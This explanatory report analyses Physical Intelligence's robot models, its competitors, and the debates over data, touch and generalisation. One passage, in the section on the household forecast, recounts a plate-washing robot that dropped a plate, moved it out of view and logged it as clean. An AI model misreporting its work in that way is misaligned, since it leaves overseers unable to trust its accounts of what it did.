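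A robot model is harder for a developer to use than a language model. A language model returns text, which any app can use, but a robot model has to move a particular set of joints. One model can control many robots by using a fixed-length list of numbers, which has grown from 18 numbers in π0 to about 38. Even so, Levine says that a model generally needs data from the robot it will control. For this reason, customers currently start by uploading data and fine-tuning a model, as Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes.

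Mistakes also matter more. The first version of ChatGPT made many errors, but people could rephrase a question until they got a useful answer. A robot that needs this much attention loses most of its value, as Levine points out. Hausman replies that many jobs don't require perfection, and that people would accept 95% reliability from a robot that folds laundry. This is reasonable when each shirt is a separate job. But if cleaning a kitchen takes ten steps, and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it will finish the whole job in only about 60% of attempts:

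0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. Both figures are for a robot that can't recover from a mistake, so one that notices and fixes its own errors would do much better.

Robot data is also much scarcer than the web text used to train language models. In September 2025, Levine estimated that the company had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use to train models on images and text. He didn't know how much it would need. Robot companies may need customers to get enough data, unlike the developers of language models, who had their data before they had customers.

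Some people also use the comparison to predict timing. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and language models became capable agents around 2025. At the same pace, robots would reach that stage in about 2028. Levine is more cautious. He told The Peterman Post that robotics isn't yet at the point where more data and larger models bring predictable gains, because researchers are still working out what to scale up. If he is right, the company can't tell its investors with much confidence what another billion dollars will achieve.

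### What the founders have forecast

The founders' forecasts vary a lot. In an April 2025 interview, Hausman and Lachy Groom said 15 years was a realistic starting assumption, similar to the path of self-driving cars, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). They wanted robots to reach 98% to 99% reliability before selling them for homes. At the time, π0.5 succeeded in roughly 50% to 80% of attempts at tasks in unfamiliar homes.

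Five months later, Levine was more optimistic. He hoped within one or two years a robot would be doing something useful for people who wanted it done. When Patel pressed him for a date by which a robot could run a household on its own, he settled on a median estimate of five years, or 2030.

The first of Levine's forecasts came true quickly. By late 2025, Hausman said the company had deployed a robot in a commercial setting, which he had expected to take about five years. By February 2026, two partners, Weave and Ultra, were using the company's models to fold laundry and pack orders for customers, though people still stepped in remotely when the robots got stuck.

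It's too early to judge the household forecast. In a 2026 interview with The Peterman Post, Levine said that robots might start doing structured jobs "now or next year" and less structured ones, such as housework, a few years later, which is still consistent with a forecast of 2030. But he also described a robot that washed plates and kept a written record of its progress. It dropped a plate on the floor, moved so that the plate was out of view, and recorded it as clean. That robot isn't reliable enough to work alone in a kitchen for six months, which is the kind of job Levine has in mind.

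Davis noted in *Inside Physical Intelligence's $5.6B Robot Brain* that the company's robots were still folding laundry two years after she first covered it. That may understate the progress, because folding an unfamiliar shirt in an unfamiliar room is far harder than repeating a rehearsed demonstration, even though the two look much the same.

### Why investors say they paid

CapitalG, as an investor in Physical Intelligence, has a financial interest in making the company look good. It argues that people spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on physical work, and calls human physical labour the largest market in history. That spending is an upper limit on what robots might replace, not an estimate of what Physical Intelligence might earn.

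Thrive looks for companies that would change the world if they succeeded, according to Sourcery's *Inside Thrive Capital*. Philip Clark, a partner at the firm, told Fortune (2025) that he imagines aliens asking how the world works, and that Thrive has to believe its companies would come up in the answer. These criteria are mostly about how much a company's success would matter, rather than how likely it is. A venture fund can reasonably make an investment that will probably fail if the possible gain is large enough.

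Sequoia's reasons are even less specific to Physical Intelligence. It also backs Skild, and Sequoia's *Partnering with Skild* makes the same argument that robotics is a software problem. An investor can accept that argument and still be unsure which company will win.

Investors have also described the technology more confidently than the people who build it. In November 2025, CapitalG credited π\*0.6 with "production-ready reliability". Around the same time, Springenberg told Sequoia that performance still needed quite a bit of work before businesses would want to rely on the robots every day, and that the company didn't yet know how to handle all the unusual failures. In 2026, Levine still called getting from 95% reliability to nearly 100% an unsolved problem.

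### What would prove the premises wrong

A simple test of the first premise would be to have a skilled person teleoperate one of the company's robots through a full working shift. If the robot were still too slow or broke down too often to be worth paying for, better intelligence alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Researchers could test the second premise by giving a specialist model and a general one the same budget for a single job, including the rare problems that are supposed to favour the generalist. If the specialist kept winning, the case for breadth would be much weaker. The third premise would fail if the hundredth customer needed about as much new data, engineering time and remote help as the tenth. The fourth would fail if a company that started with one paid job later built an equally general model.

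One milestone Levine has named is a robot that can start work in a new place, do an acceptable job, and then improve from its own experience until it is reliable enough to be useful. If robots in many different workplaces kept getting stuck at around 50% despite collecting more data, deployment wouldn't provide the improvement the company is counting on.

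## The case that the profits will go to other companies

Even if Physical Intelligence is right that one general model will run most robots, other companies could earn most of the money. Skild AI, which also makes models for other companies' robots, already has dozens of paying customers. Figure, Tesla and 1X build robots as well as models, so they can charge for both. Some of the largest AI companies are also working on robot models, which they can afford to give away or sell cheaply because they make their money elsewhere.

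### Selling early

Skild AI wants to build nearly the same product as Physical Intelligence. *Announcing Series C* (Skild AI, 2026) describes one general-purpose brain for any robot and any task. The company raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of over $14 billion, in a round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. It differs from Physical Intelligence mainly in that it started selling sooner. *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue* (Popa, 2026) reports that Skild had more than 60 customers by September, up from eight earlier in the year.

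Skild AI argues in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* that "in robotics, you cannot leave deployment until the end." Its robot took a week to cook its first egg, then another two months to do it reliably with different eggs and in different kitchens. Customers also care about speed and running costs, which researchers may neglect. On a factory line with ten stations, one slow robot holds up the other nine, however accurate it is. A model that needs new training whenever suppliers change their parts or factories rearrange their workstations is expensive to keep running. Skild says this problem led it to build S1, a model that learns a task from a single video without further training.

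Skild's argument about data addresses Sergey Levine's example of the welding robot, which records a million welds and learns little else. Skild agrees that a robot that opens a bottle reliably gains almost nothing from thousands of further successes. But it says those recordings can still help a general model that is learning many jobs at once. Skild describes a "flywheel" in which the improved model needs less extra training for the next customer, whose robots then supply more data.

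This is plausible, since Skild's customers use robots for deliveries, security, cooking and assembly, a far more varied set of tasks than welding. But Skild hasn't published how much extra training its newest customers needed compared with its first ones, which would show whether the flywheel works.

### What Skild's revenue consists of

In September 2026, Skild announced that its annual revenue had passed $100 million. This is a *run rate*, meaning what a full year would bring in at the recent pace, or about $8.3 million a month. Popa reports that the software runs on "hundreds of robots". If that means 500, each robot brings in:

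$100 million ÷ 500 = $200,000 a year

Few factories would pay that much for software alone. The revenue probably includes payment for robots, installation or development work, all of which are less profitable than software.

Skild attributes 10% of its revenue to mobility and 4% to "Fetch solutions", but doesn't break down the other 86%. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2021, and Bloomberg's *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies' Robotics Automation Unit* (2026) reported in April that Skild had bought Zebra's robotics automation division. If the 4% covers everything Skild gained in that deal, the acquisition accounts for very little of its growth.

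S1 doesn't account for much of the money either. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that Skild had released the model only two weeks before the announcement and planned to deploy it by 2027. Two of Skild's named customers, Sumitomo Wiring Systems and Mitsui, were still preparing or piloting their S1 robots. Most of the money must therefore come from earlier software and related work.

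The 2025 figure is also hard to interpret. Skild says its revenue grew from zero to about $30 million in a few months of 2025, but it also says its first commercial deployment was around November of that year. Either Skild earned the $30 million in under two months, or the figure is annualised or includes other work.

Even so, Skild has paying customers, and Physical Intelligence reportedly had no revenue in October. Karol Hausman's warning that startups shrink to a single application doesn't describe Skild well so far. Physical Intelligence could better argue that Skild may be turning into an installation business, which has to hire more engineers for every new customer. Physical Intelligence wants to sell its model to companies that specialise in each application and leave the installation to them. This would be more profitable per dollar of sales, as long as enough such companies exist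 and can make the model work without much help.

### Building the whole robot

Figure, Tesla and 1X believe that a robot's body, training data and model have to be designed together. A company that controls all three can put a camera wherever the model needs one, and all its recordings come from the same type of body. Figure ended a partnership with OpenAI in early 2025 and now trains its own vision-language-action model, Helix. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said that language had become a smaller problem than controlling a robot at high speed.

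Figure had about 740 robots operating by the end of June 2026, more than its 600 employees, although that count doesn't show how many work for paying customers. In May, a group of its robots sorted packages on a livestream for almost a week. In a ten-hour contest, one robot did 98.5% as well as a person. This is strong evidence that a company with its own hardware can get good results on one repetitive job, but we can learn little from it about less predictable work. To get the varied data it lacks, Figure launched a service in August that pays people to wear sensors while they work. It expects to spend $1 billion on the service over a year, nearly as much as Physical Intelligence had raised in total by the end of 2025.

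Tesla and 1X have further to go. Dina notes that Elon Musk compares training Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to raising a toddler, which suggests that it still needs a lot of teaching. 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The company planned to have remote operators take over when the robot couldn't do a job.

A company that sells the whole robot can also set one low price for everything, which could leave little for a separate supplier of models. Adcock said in May that Figure would soon lease its robot to households for about $600 a month, or $7,200 a year. For comparison, manufacturers shipped 49,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, for about $1.5 billion, according to a Chinese study cited in Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026). That is an average of about $30,600 per robot, or $6,120 a year over five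 years. A company that bought one of these robots and matched Figure's price would have this much left each year for the model, repairs and its own profit:

$7,200 − $6,120 = $1,080

But Physical Intelligence doesn't need humanoids. Two of the $3,000 arms that Levine uses would cost $1,200 a year over the same five years, which leaves $6,000 before the cost of a base, cameras and a computer. Cheap bodies therefore help the company by making robots affordable and leaving more of the customer's money for the model.

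Whole-robot companies may also lose some of their advantage as parts become easier to buy. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article on the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, quotes Jiabin, an entrepreneur who develops uses for robots. He says only a few companies in the world make a certain kind of three-fingered hand, but expects more than ten to make one next year. He thinks that once good hands and good models are both on sale, whole-robot companies will look like PC makers, which mostly assembled other firms' components.

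A company that builds its own hardware still has to move its model from one robot design to another. Figure is on its third generation of robots and melted down most of the second in September 2026. Recordings from the old robots remain useful only to the extent that what a model learns from them carries over to the new one.

### Models that anyone can get

Physical Intelligence would struggle to charge much for its model if customers could get one nearly as good for free. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so a free robot model can pay for itself if it leads people to buy more of them. Nvidia's sales for robots, cars and drones already come to about $10 billion a year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites the Wall Street Journal. That is only about 3% of its revenue. Nvidia published the weights of earlier models in its GR00T series, and it unveiled GR00T 2 at the start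 of December 2026, according to *Robotics & physical AI*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

The Financial Times considers Google DeepMind the current leader in AI for robots, according to a summary of its report in 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026). DeepMind updated its Gemini Robotics models in November and said it had tested them on humanoid robots on Mercedes production lines. OpenAI is hiring people to develop robot parts.

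General-purpose chatbot models may also take over part of the job without special robot training. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 had brought breakthroughs in planning tasks and navigation. π0.7 can already take its subtasks from a separate model, so a customer could use a general model to decide what a robot should do next and pay Physical Intelligence only for the movements. Controlling a pair of arms 50 times a second is harder for a chatbot developer to copy, but it is only part of what Physical Intelligence hopes to sell.

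The Chinese laboratories are at an earlier stage. DeepSeek advertised for robotics researchers in the first week of December, and MiniMax has posted a similar job. Moonshot has a small team, some of whom work on robots only part-time, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. One analyst in the newspaper argues that China can combine open models with mass-produced hardware, which would give robot makers a cheap model to control their machines. Another warns that these laboratories aren't used to the cost of collecting robot data. DeepSeek's skill at training language models therefore doesn't guarantee that it will soon have a good robot model.

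DeepSeek has moved closer to the data through a deal with Unitree. It invested 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's stock market listing, and the two companies agreed to develop models for humanoids together, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek invests 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's Shanghai IPO*. Unitree will favour DeepSeek when it buys model training and technical services, and DeepSeek will favour Unitree's robots. 凤凰网 puts the stake at about 2% of Unitree, but Reuters reports it as 2.31% of the shares in one part of the listing, which is a much smaller share of the whole company. The agreement doesn't stop Unitree from using other models, but it makes one of China's best-known robot makers a less likely customer for Physical Intelligence.

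Robot makers elsewhere in China are also spending heavily on AI (Reuters, *China's robot makers have mastered the moves*, 2026). One startup, Spirit AI, says its model was the first from China to top RoboArena, a public ranking of robot models (Feng, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, 2026).

Physical Intelligence also has competitors in the API business. Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, describes two. Dream Labs opened its API in October, the same month as Physical Intelligence, and charges by how long the robot works. The Chinese company Dexmal has offered one since July. In November, Dexmal added training with RECAP, the reinforcement learning method that Physical Intelligence developed for π\*0.6 and described publicly. Li's article shows that a competitor could turn published research into a product within a year, but it is very favourable to Dexmal and mostly repeats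 the company's own results, so it doesn't show that Dexmal's service works as well as Physical Intelligence's.

### What Physical Intelligence gave away and what it keeps

Physical Intelligence has supplied some of the free models it now competes with. It published the code and weights of π0 on 4 February 2025, about three months after announcing the model (Physical Intelligence, 2025). The release also included a version that uses FAST tokens, several versions fine-tuned for common research robots, and code for fine-tuning the model on other robots. The company said that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune the model for a variety of tasks in its own experiments. But it had developed π0 for its own robots, and it warned users that the model "may or may not work for you". In September 2025 it added the weights of π0.5.

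The company explained that no single laboratory could solve the remaining problems, and it hoped for feedback, larger shared datasets and uses it hadn't thought of. The releases probably helped the business too. 钛媒体 notes that researchers often compare their own models against π0 and π0.5, so many robotics engineers know the company's models before they consider paying for one.

Other companies can now build on them too. Multiverse Computing, which specialises in shrinking AI models, has made π0.5 60% smaller. The smaller versions run on a cheap computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original, and the company says they also score higher on three public tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A customer can run such a model inside the robot, without an API fee or an internet connection.

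Physical Intelligence has not released the weights of π\*0.6 or π0.7, or most of the recordings it trained them on. Outside developers can fine-tune its latest models through the API, but they can't download the fine-tuned models. The company released the weights of π0 after three months and those of π0.5 after five, but it has held back those of π\*0.6 for more than a year. It still publishes its methods, so rivals can read how the newer models work, but they would have to collect their own data and pay for their own training. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much better the data makes the model.

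The company also depends on open models from others, and builds its own on Google's. Because these models are free, Physical Intelligence and its competitors avoid the high cost of training a vision-language model from scratch.

### Investors with competing interests

Google's parent, Alphabet, is therefore a supplier, a competitor and, through CapitalG, a part-owner of Physical Intelligence. OpenAI is both an investor and a likely competitor. Both companies could make money whether Physical Intelligence succeeds or loses to their own better models, so their investments are weaker evidence of confidence in the company than an investment from someone with nothing else at stake in robotics. Jeff Bezos has invested in Skild and Figure as well as Physical Intelligence.

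Having a competitor as a shareholder can also be a practical problem, because investors often receive confidential information about a company's plans. The company can restrict what it shares with a rival, though. But a large investor is also a natural buyer if Physical Intelligence ever wants to sell.

### What would decide who earns the money

Physical Intelligence's prices depend most on how hard it is for customers to switch to another model. Almond, an early user of its API, needed four days to get a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for building more robots, according to Li. That speed helps sell the service, but a competitor might be able to win a customer over nearly as quickly. Dexmal accepts recordings in LeRobot, a widely used format, so a customer with data in that format can try the same task on Dexmal's model. Switching should get harder after a customer has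 spent months correcting a model's rare failures, because it would have to check all of those cases again.

钛媒体's interviews suggest that some customers might never become regular users. Jiabin expects Chinese robot makers to pay to test their machines with Physical Intelligence's model, but he thinks a continuing fee would be too expensive for many deployments because human labour in China is still fairly cheap. Physical Intelligence hasn't published its prices, so this is a guess about demand. Industrial customers may also want to run the model on their own premises and have somebody take responsibility when a robot fails. If the company that installs the robot does so, it can probably charge for it.

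Exclusive data could protect a model company even if customers can leave. Gashero, a robotics engineer whom 钛媒体 interviewed, thinks the strongest robot companies won't upload their recordings, since Physical Intelligence could use them to improve a model that also serves their competitors. If customers' contracts let Physical Intelligence train on their data, each customer will make the model better for the next, which is the flywheel Skild hopes for. If most customers refuse, Physical Intelligence will have to keep paying for its own data, and Figure's control over its robots will look like a bigger advantage.

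The gap between open and closed models limits what anyone can charge for a closed one. If a free model can do a customer's job as well as π0.7, the customer has little reason to pay for more than hosting and support. Average scores can't show whether it does, because a small difference can matter a lot in a factory. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day needs help ten times at 99% success, but only once at 99.9%. A company whose closed model made that difference could charge for nearly all the labour it saved, but only until a free model caught up.

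## The case that the models lack the data and the sense of touch they need

Every company selling or giving away a robot model assumes that recordings of movement can teach a robot to handle things well. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg doubt that this will happen soon. Brooks thinks the recordings leave out touch, which people rely on whenever they use their hands, and Goldberg thinks there are far too few recordings. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that a robot also has to learn to predict what its movements will do.

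### What the cameras miss

Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) is mainly about Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on videos of people at work.

Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved enormously once computers learned from large amounts of data instead of rules. Brooks argues that in all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered, so these successes don't show that a computer can learn anything from raw data, as many people concluded. Speech software cuts sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and splits each piece into frequencies, using methods from telephone engineering. Image software keeps neighbouring pixels together. Language models start from writing, which people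 invented to carry language across distance and time.

Engineers don't know which parts of the touch signal a model needs, because nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else, as people can with sound, images and language.

Human touch produces a lot of data to record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

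A video of her first attempt would show where her fingers went, but not how hard they squeezed or what she felt just before she adjusted her grip. A million similar videos wouldn't fill this gap, because they would all lack the same information.

Brooks also thinks current methods learn the wrong kind of rule. A policy turns the latest sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go.

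Physical Intelligence relies heavily on teleoperation, which has much the same problem. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators feel no force at the robot's wrists and nothing through its fingers. π0 receives only images, an instruction and joint angles. If its gripper stops before fully closing, the joint angles indicate that it is holding something, but the model has no touch data to show when the object starts to slip.

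### How much work needs touch

The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand. Her case suggests that touch makes people much faster, but not that the task is impossible without it. Physical Intelligence tested real-time chunking on tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, using a model that had no touch readings.

Teleoperation also provides a more general reply to Brooks. If a person can do a job through a robot without a sense of touch, the cameras and joint angles must provide enough information for that job. His argument is strongest for jobs that a teleoperator can't do, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag.

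Laundry is one of the easier jobs in this respect. Holson says that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force, the robot can see its grip, and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres is enough. The towel-folding robots that DeGeurin (2026) reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* are therefore consistent with what Brooks had written a year earlier, although DeGeurin described the task as one of robots' trickiest yet.

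Robots trained on demonstrations now look more precise than the 1 to 3 centimetres Holson guessed from videos. In April 2026, robots using a model from the startup Generalist AI packed phones more than 100 times in a row, a job that includes fitting a phone into a case. Generalist doesn't say whether the robots had touch sensors, so the result is better evidence about precision than about touch.

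Simpler hands also reduce the problem. In The Investor's Podcast episode *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, Goldberg argues that simple grippers often do better than hands modelled on human ones, though he thinks tying shoelaces is still too complex for robots.

Researchers can also add touch to the training data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while touch sensors in its fingers and palm record the contact. The wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond collecting only images, but says it is still far from capturing everything a person feels.

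Adding touch would be harder for Physical Intelligence than adding another camera. Camera images are similar across robots, but touch sensors vary a lot and many robots have none. The company could add touch readings during fine-tuning, but its model would have learned nothing about them from earlier recordings made without touch sensors.

Brooks hasn't become more optimistic in 2026. In January, he predicted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In July, he kept to his forecast in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030. He saw no real progress towards robots that could help elderly people wash or get out of bed, and complained that humanoid companies film their demonstrations in homes that resemble movie sets.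 In August, he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and that new hardware takes even longer to spread widely than the 20 years typical of software.

None of these essays discusses the results from Generalist or Physical Intelligence. Brooks also compares robots with human hands, which is a higher standard than many customers need. A laundry might pay for a pair of robot arms that can only fold clothes, even though they would be far less capable than a person.

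### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of covered about one year. He cites a post on X by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, for the 100,000-year figure. Goldberg is a professor at Berkeley, like Sergey Levine, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines.

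The 10,000 hours of recordings behind π0 match the other side of his comparison:

10,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 1.1 years

A company could fill the gap in a decade if it had 10,000 robots recording day and night:

100,000 years ÷ 10,000 robots = 10 years

But a teleoperator working full time records at most about 2,000 hours a year. With one operator per robot, the same 10,000 robots would need about 44 years. The 100,000 years equal 876 million hours, so at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the operators alone would cost about $17.5 billion, more than eight times what Physical Intelligence has reportedly raised. The true cost would be higher because, according to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful.

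Goldberg considers two cheaper sources of data, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and contact, which are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but working out exact finger movements in three dimensions from flat images is extremely difficult.

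He therefore recommends putting robots to work now. Engineers would combine learned models with older methods, such as planning a path with geometry, to make a robot reliable at one job. The robot would then collect data while it earned money. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years this way.

Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach. In his own example, Ambi collected about 5.5 years of data per calendar year, and at that rate it would need 18,000 years to close the gap. The approach needs far more robots and, as Levine's welding robot example suggests, far more varied jobs.

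Goldberg does agree with Physical Intelligence that general models trained on data will eventually overtake traditional engineering, but he doubts that investors will wait that long.

### What an hour of data is worth

The size of the gap depends on which language model Goldberg's robot data has to match. Potter says OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, while the largest current models use tens of trillions. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute without stopping, the reading times are:

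| Training text | Reading time in hours | Reading time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 15 million | About 1,700 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 1 billion | About 114,000 |

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is about right for a current model. But GPT-3 was already useful for some jobs, and a person would need only about 1,700 years to read the text it was trained on.

Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with movement. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens. An hour of shirt folding comes to about 190,000 tokens at FAST's rate of 53 per second, not counting camera images. The robot doesn't necessarily learn ten times as much, because movements are repetitive and a writer can sum up a day's work in a sentence.

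The comparison also leaves out the general knowledge that Physical Intelligence's models get from the web, so they need robot data mainly to learn movement. But recordings from one robot may be of limited use to another, while any language model can learn from the same text.

A month after Goldberg's editorial, Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence needed only 10 to 100 times as much data as it had. The two Berkeley professors' estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000, and there is no agreed way to decide which measure is better.

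LeCun often compares robots with a four-year-old, who has been awake for only about 16,000 hours yet can handle unfamiliar objects better than they can. π0 was trained on more than half that many hours of data. If the child is a fair comparison, the robots' main problem is how they learn or what they can sense, and more hours of the same recordings may not solve it. The child also has a sense of touch throughout, which supports Brooks's argument, and an inherited brain and body that no robot starts with.

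### What half a million hours achieved

The best evidence that companies can collect data much faster than Goldberg assumed comes from Generalist AI, which raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*). The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, with more than 10,000 added each week. By April 2026, *GEN-1* put the total at over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years.

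Goldberg's figure of one year of data had grown to 57 years in under eight months. Even so, a company adding 10,000 hours a week would need nearly 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If its total doubled every year instead, it would match the time a person would need to read GPT-3's training text in about five years, and reach 100,000 years of data in about 11. Goldberg was still making his argument in January 2026, in an interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

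Generalist keeps costs down by recording people instead of robots. The people wear inexpensive devices while they work, and the company uses no robot data until it fine-tunes its models. Recording people also partly answers Brooks. People who can feel what they are holding move faster and more smoothly than teleoperators, so the recordings include the adjustments they make by touch. A model can copy those adjustments, but without touch readings it has to infer from other signals when to make them.

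Generalist also published a scaling curve, a formula for how much a model improves with more data:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c ÷ *D*)^α

Here *D* is the amount of pre-training data, and *L* is the model's error in predicting movements for a task after fine-tuning. *D*c and α are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. If α is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. If α is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as much. Progress can therefore be predictable but still require more data than is practical to collect.

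A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes its task, so Generalist also tested real robots, in trials where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. Models pre-trained on more data succeeded more often. This is evidence against Levine's view that more data doesn't yet bring predictable gains in robotics, although it comes from one company's own data and tasks.

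Generalist's GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each task. The earlier GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 without pre-training averaged 19%. The difference between the two GEN-0 versions is the clearest evidence of what pre-training adds. GEN-1's further gain is harder to attribute to one cause, because Generalist also improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning. The company acknowledges that some other tasks had success rates below 99%.

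In August, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that could attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task, the rate rose to 83%. These rates are too low for most paid work, but they make it less likely that every new job will need its own large dataset.

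Generalist's research also found that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount, which casts doubt on counting hours at all. Investors seem to consider more than hours too, since they valued Generalist at less than a fifth of Physical Intelligence's reported $11.5 billion.

### Predicting what a movement will do

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He argues that intelligent machines need a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

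A VLA chooses a movement directly. A world model for a robot instead predicts what would happen next, given the current situation and a possible movement. A separate planning program tests many possible movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

Suppose a cup is near the edge of a table, behind a bowl. A VLA reaches for it based on patterns in its training data. A robot with a world model can compare reaching over the bowl with pushing past it, predict that pushing would knock the cup to the floor, and reject that option before moving. It might also find a solution nobody had demonstrated.

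World models could also ease the data shortage, because they can learn a lot from ordinary video. A video can show that a cup falls when it slides off a table, even though it contains no robot commands. LeCun thinks the model should predict a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel, since details such as the exact pattern of a splash are impossible to predict and rarely matter.

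Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from only about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while π0 sends its robots 50 movement commands a second.

Physical Intelligence already uses part of this idea. The image generator that works with π0.7 predicts how a scene should look after the next step. But it doesn't compare the results of different movements, so it can't show which one would knock over the cup.

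If world models turn out to work better, the company could train one on its existing robot recordings. Switching wouldn't solve the problem Brooks describes, though. A world model trained only on video can learn that a tightly squeezed egg breaks, but it has no direct measurement of how hard the hand is squeezing.

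## Does skill carry over to new homes, tasks and robots?

Physical Intelligence's plan depends on *generalisation*, which means success with places, objects, tasks or robots that were not in the training data. If a robot that has learned to clear tables in a hundred homes can clear one in a new home, each new customer costs little, as Karol Hausman and his investors expect. If it needs new recordings in every home, the company faces Ken Goldberg's data gap again with each customer. And if skill carries over poorly from one robot to another, Figure and Tesla are right to design the robot and its model together. Physical Intelligence has run experiments that bear on this disagreement.

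### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose a robot has learned to load mugs into a dishwasher. Its model might then have to handle a new object, such as a glass jug; a new place, such as another kitchen; a new task, such as making tea; or a new body, such as a robot with longer arms.

Each change causes different problems. To handle the jug, the model has to recognise it and work out how to grip it. In another kitchen, it has to cope with different lighting, cupboards and door handles. Making tea takes steps in an unfamiliar order, and perhaps unfamiliar movements. A robot with longer arms needs different joint movements, even if the job and the room stay the same. A model can be good at one kind of generalisation and poor at another, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless it specifies which kind.

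It is easier for a model to combine a task and a robot that appear separately in its training recordings than to handle something that no recording shows. Some of Physical Intelligence's best results are of the easier kind.

### Cleaning unfamiliar homes

In the π0.5 experiments of April 2025, Black and colleagues took wheeled, two-armed robots to three real homes that weren't in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with 10 attempts at each task. Most of the tasks took two to five minutes. A person gave only a general instruction for each task, and the model chose the steps. It did consistently well in all three homes.

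The scores give partial credit, so they aren't success rates. In the drawer task, a robot earns one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item inside and closing the drawer. If a robot completes all four steps in half of its attempts and does everything except close the drawer in the other half, it scores 87.5%, but its success rate is 50%.

The researchers compared models in mock kitchens and bedrooms and added a fourth task, making a bed. Each model had 40 attempts, 10 per task. The testers alternated between models so that a change in the room would affect all of them, and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. π0.5 clearly beat π0 and an improved version of π0. All three had learned from the same recordings of other robots, but π0.5 had also learned from web data and from examples of how to divide a chore into steps.

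Black and colleagues then tested how many homes a model needs to learn from. They trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same number of different examples so that any improvement would come from variety rather than more data. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves.

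This is encouraging for the company because it suggests that, for these four chores, recordings from about a hundred homes can replace recordings from the customer's own home. But all four chores were in the training data, so the experiment tested new places and objects, not new tasks.

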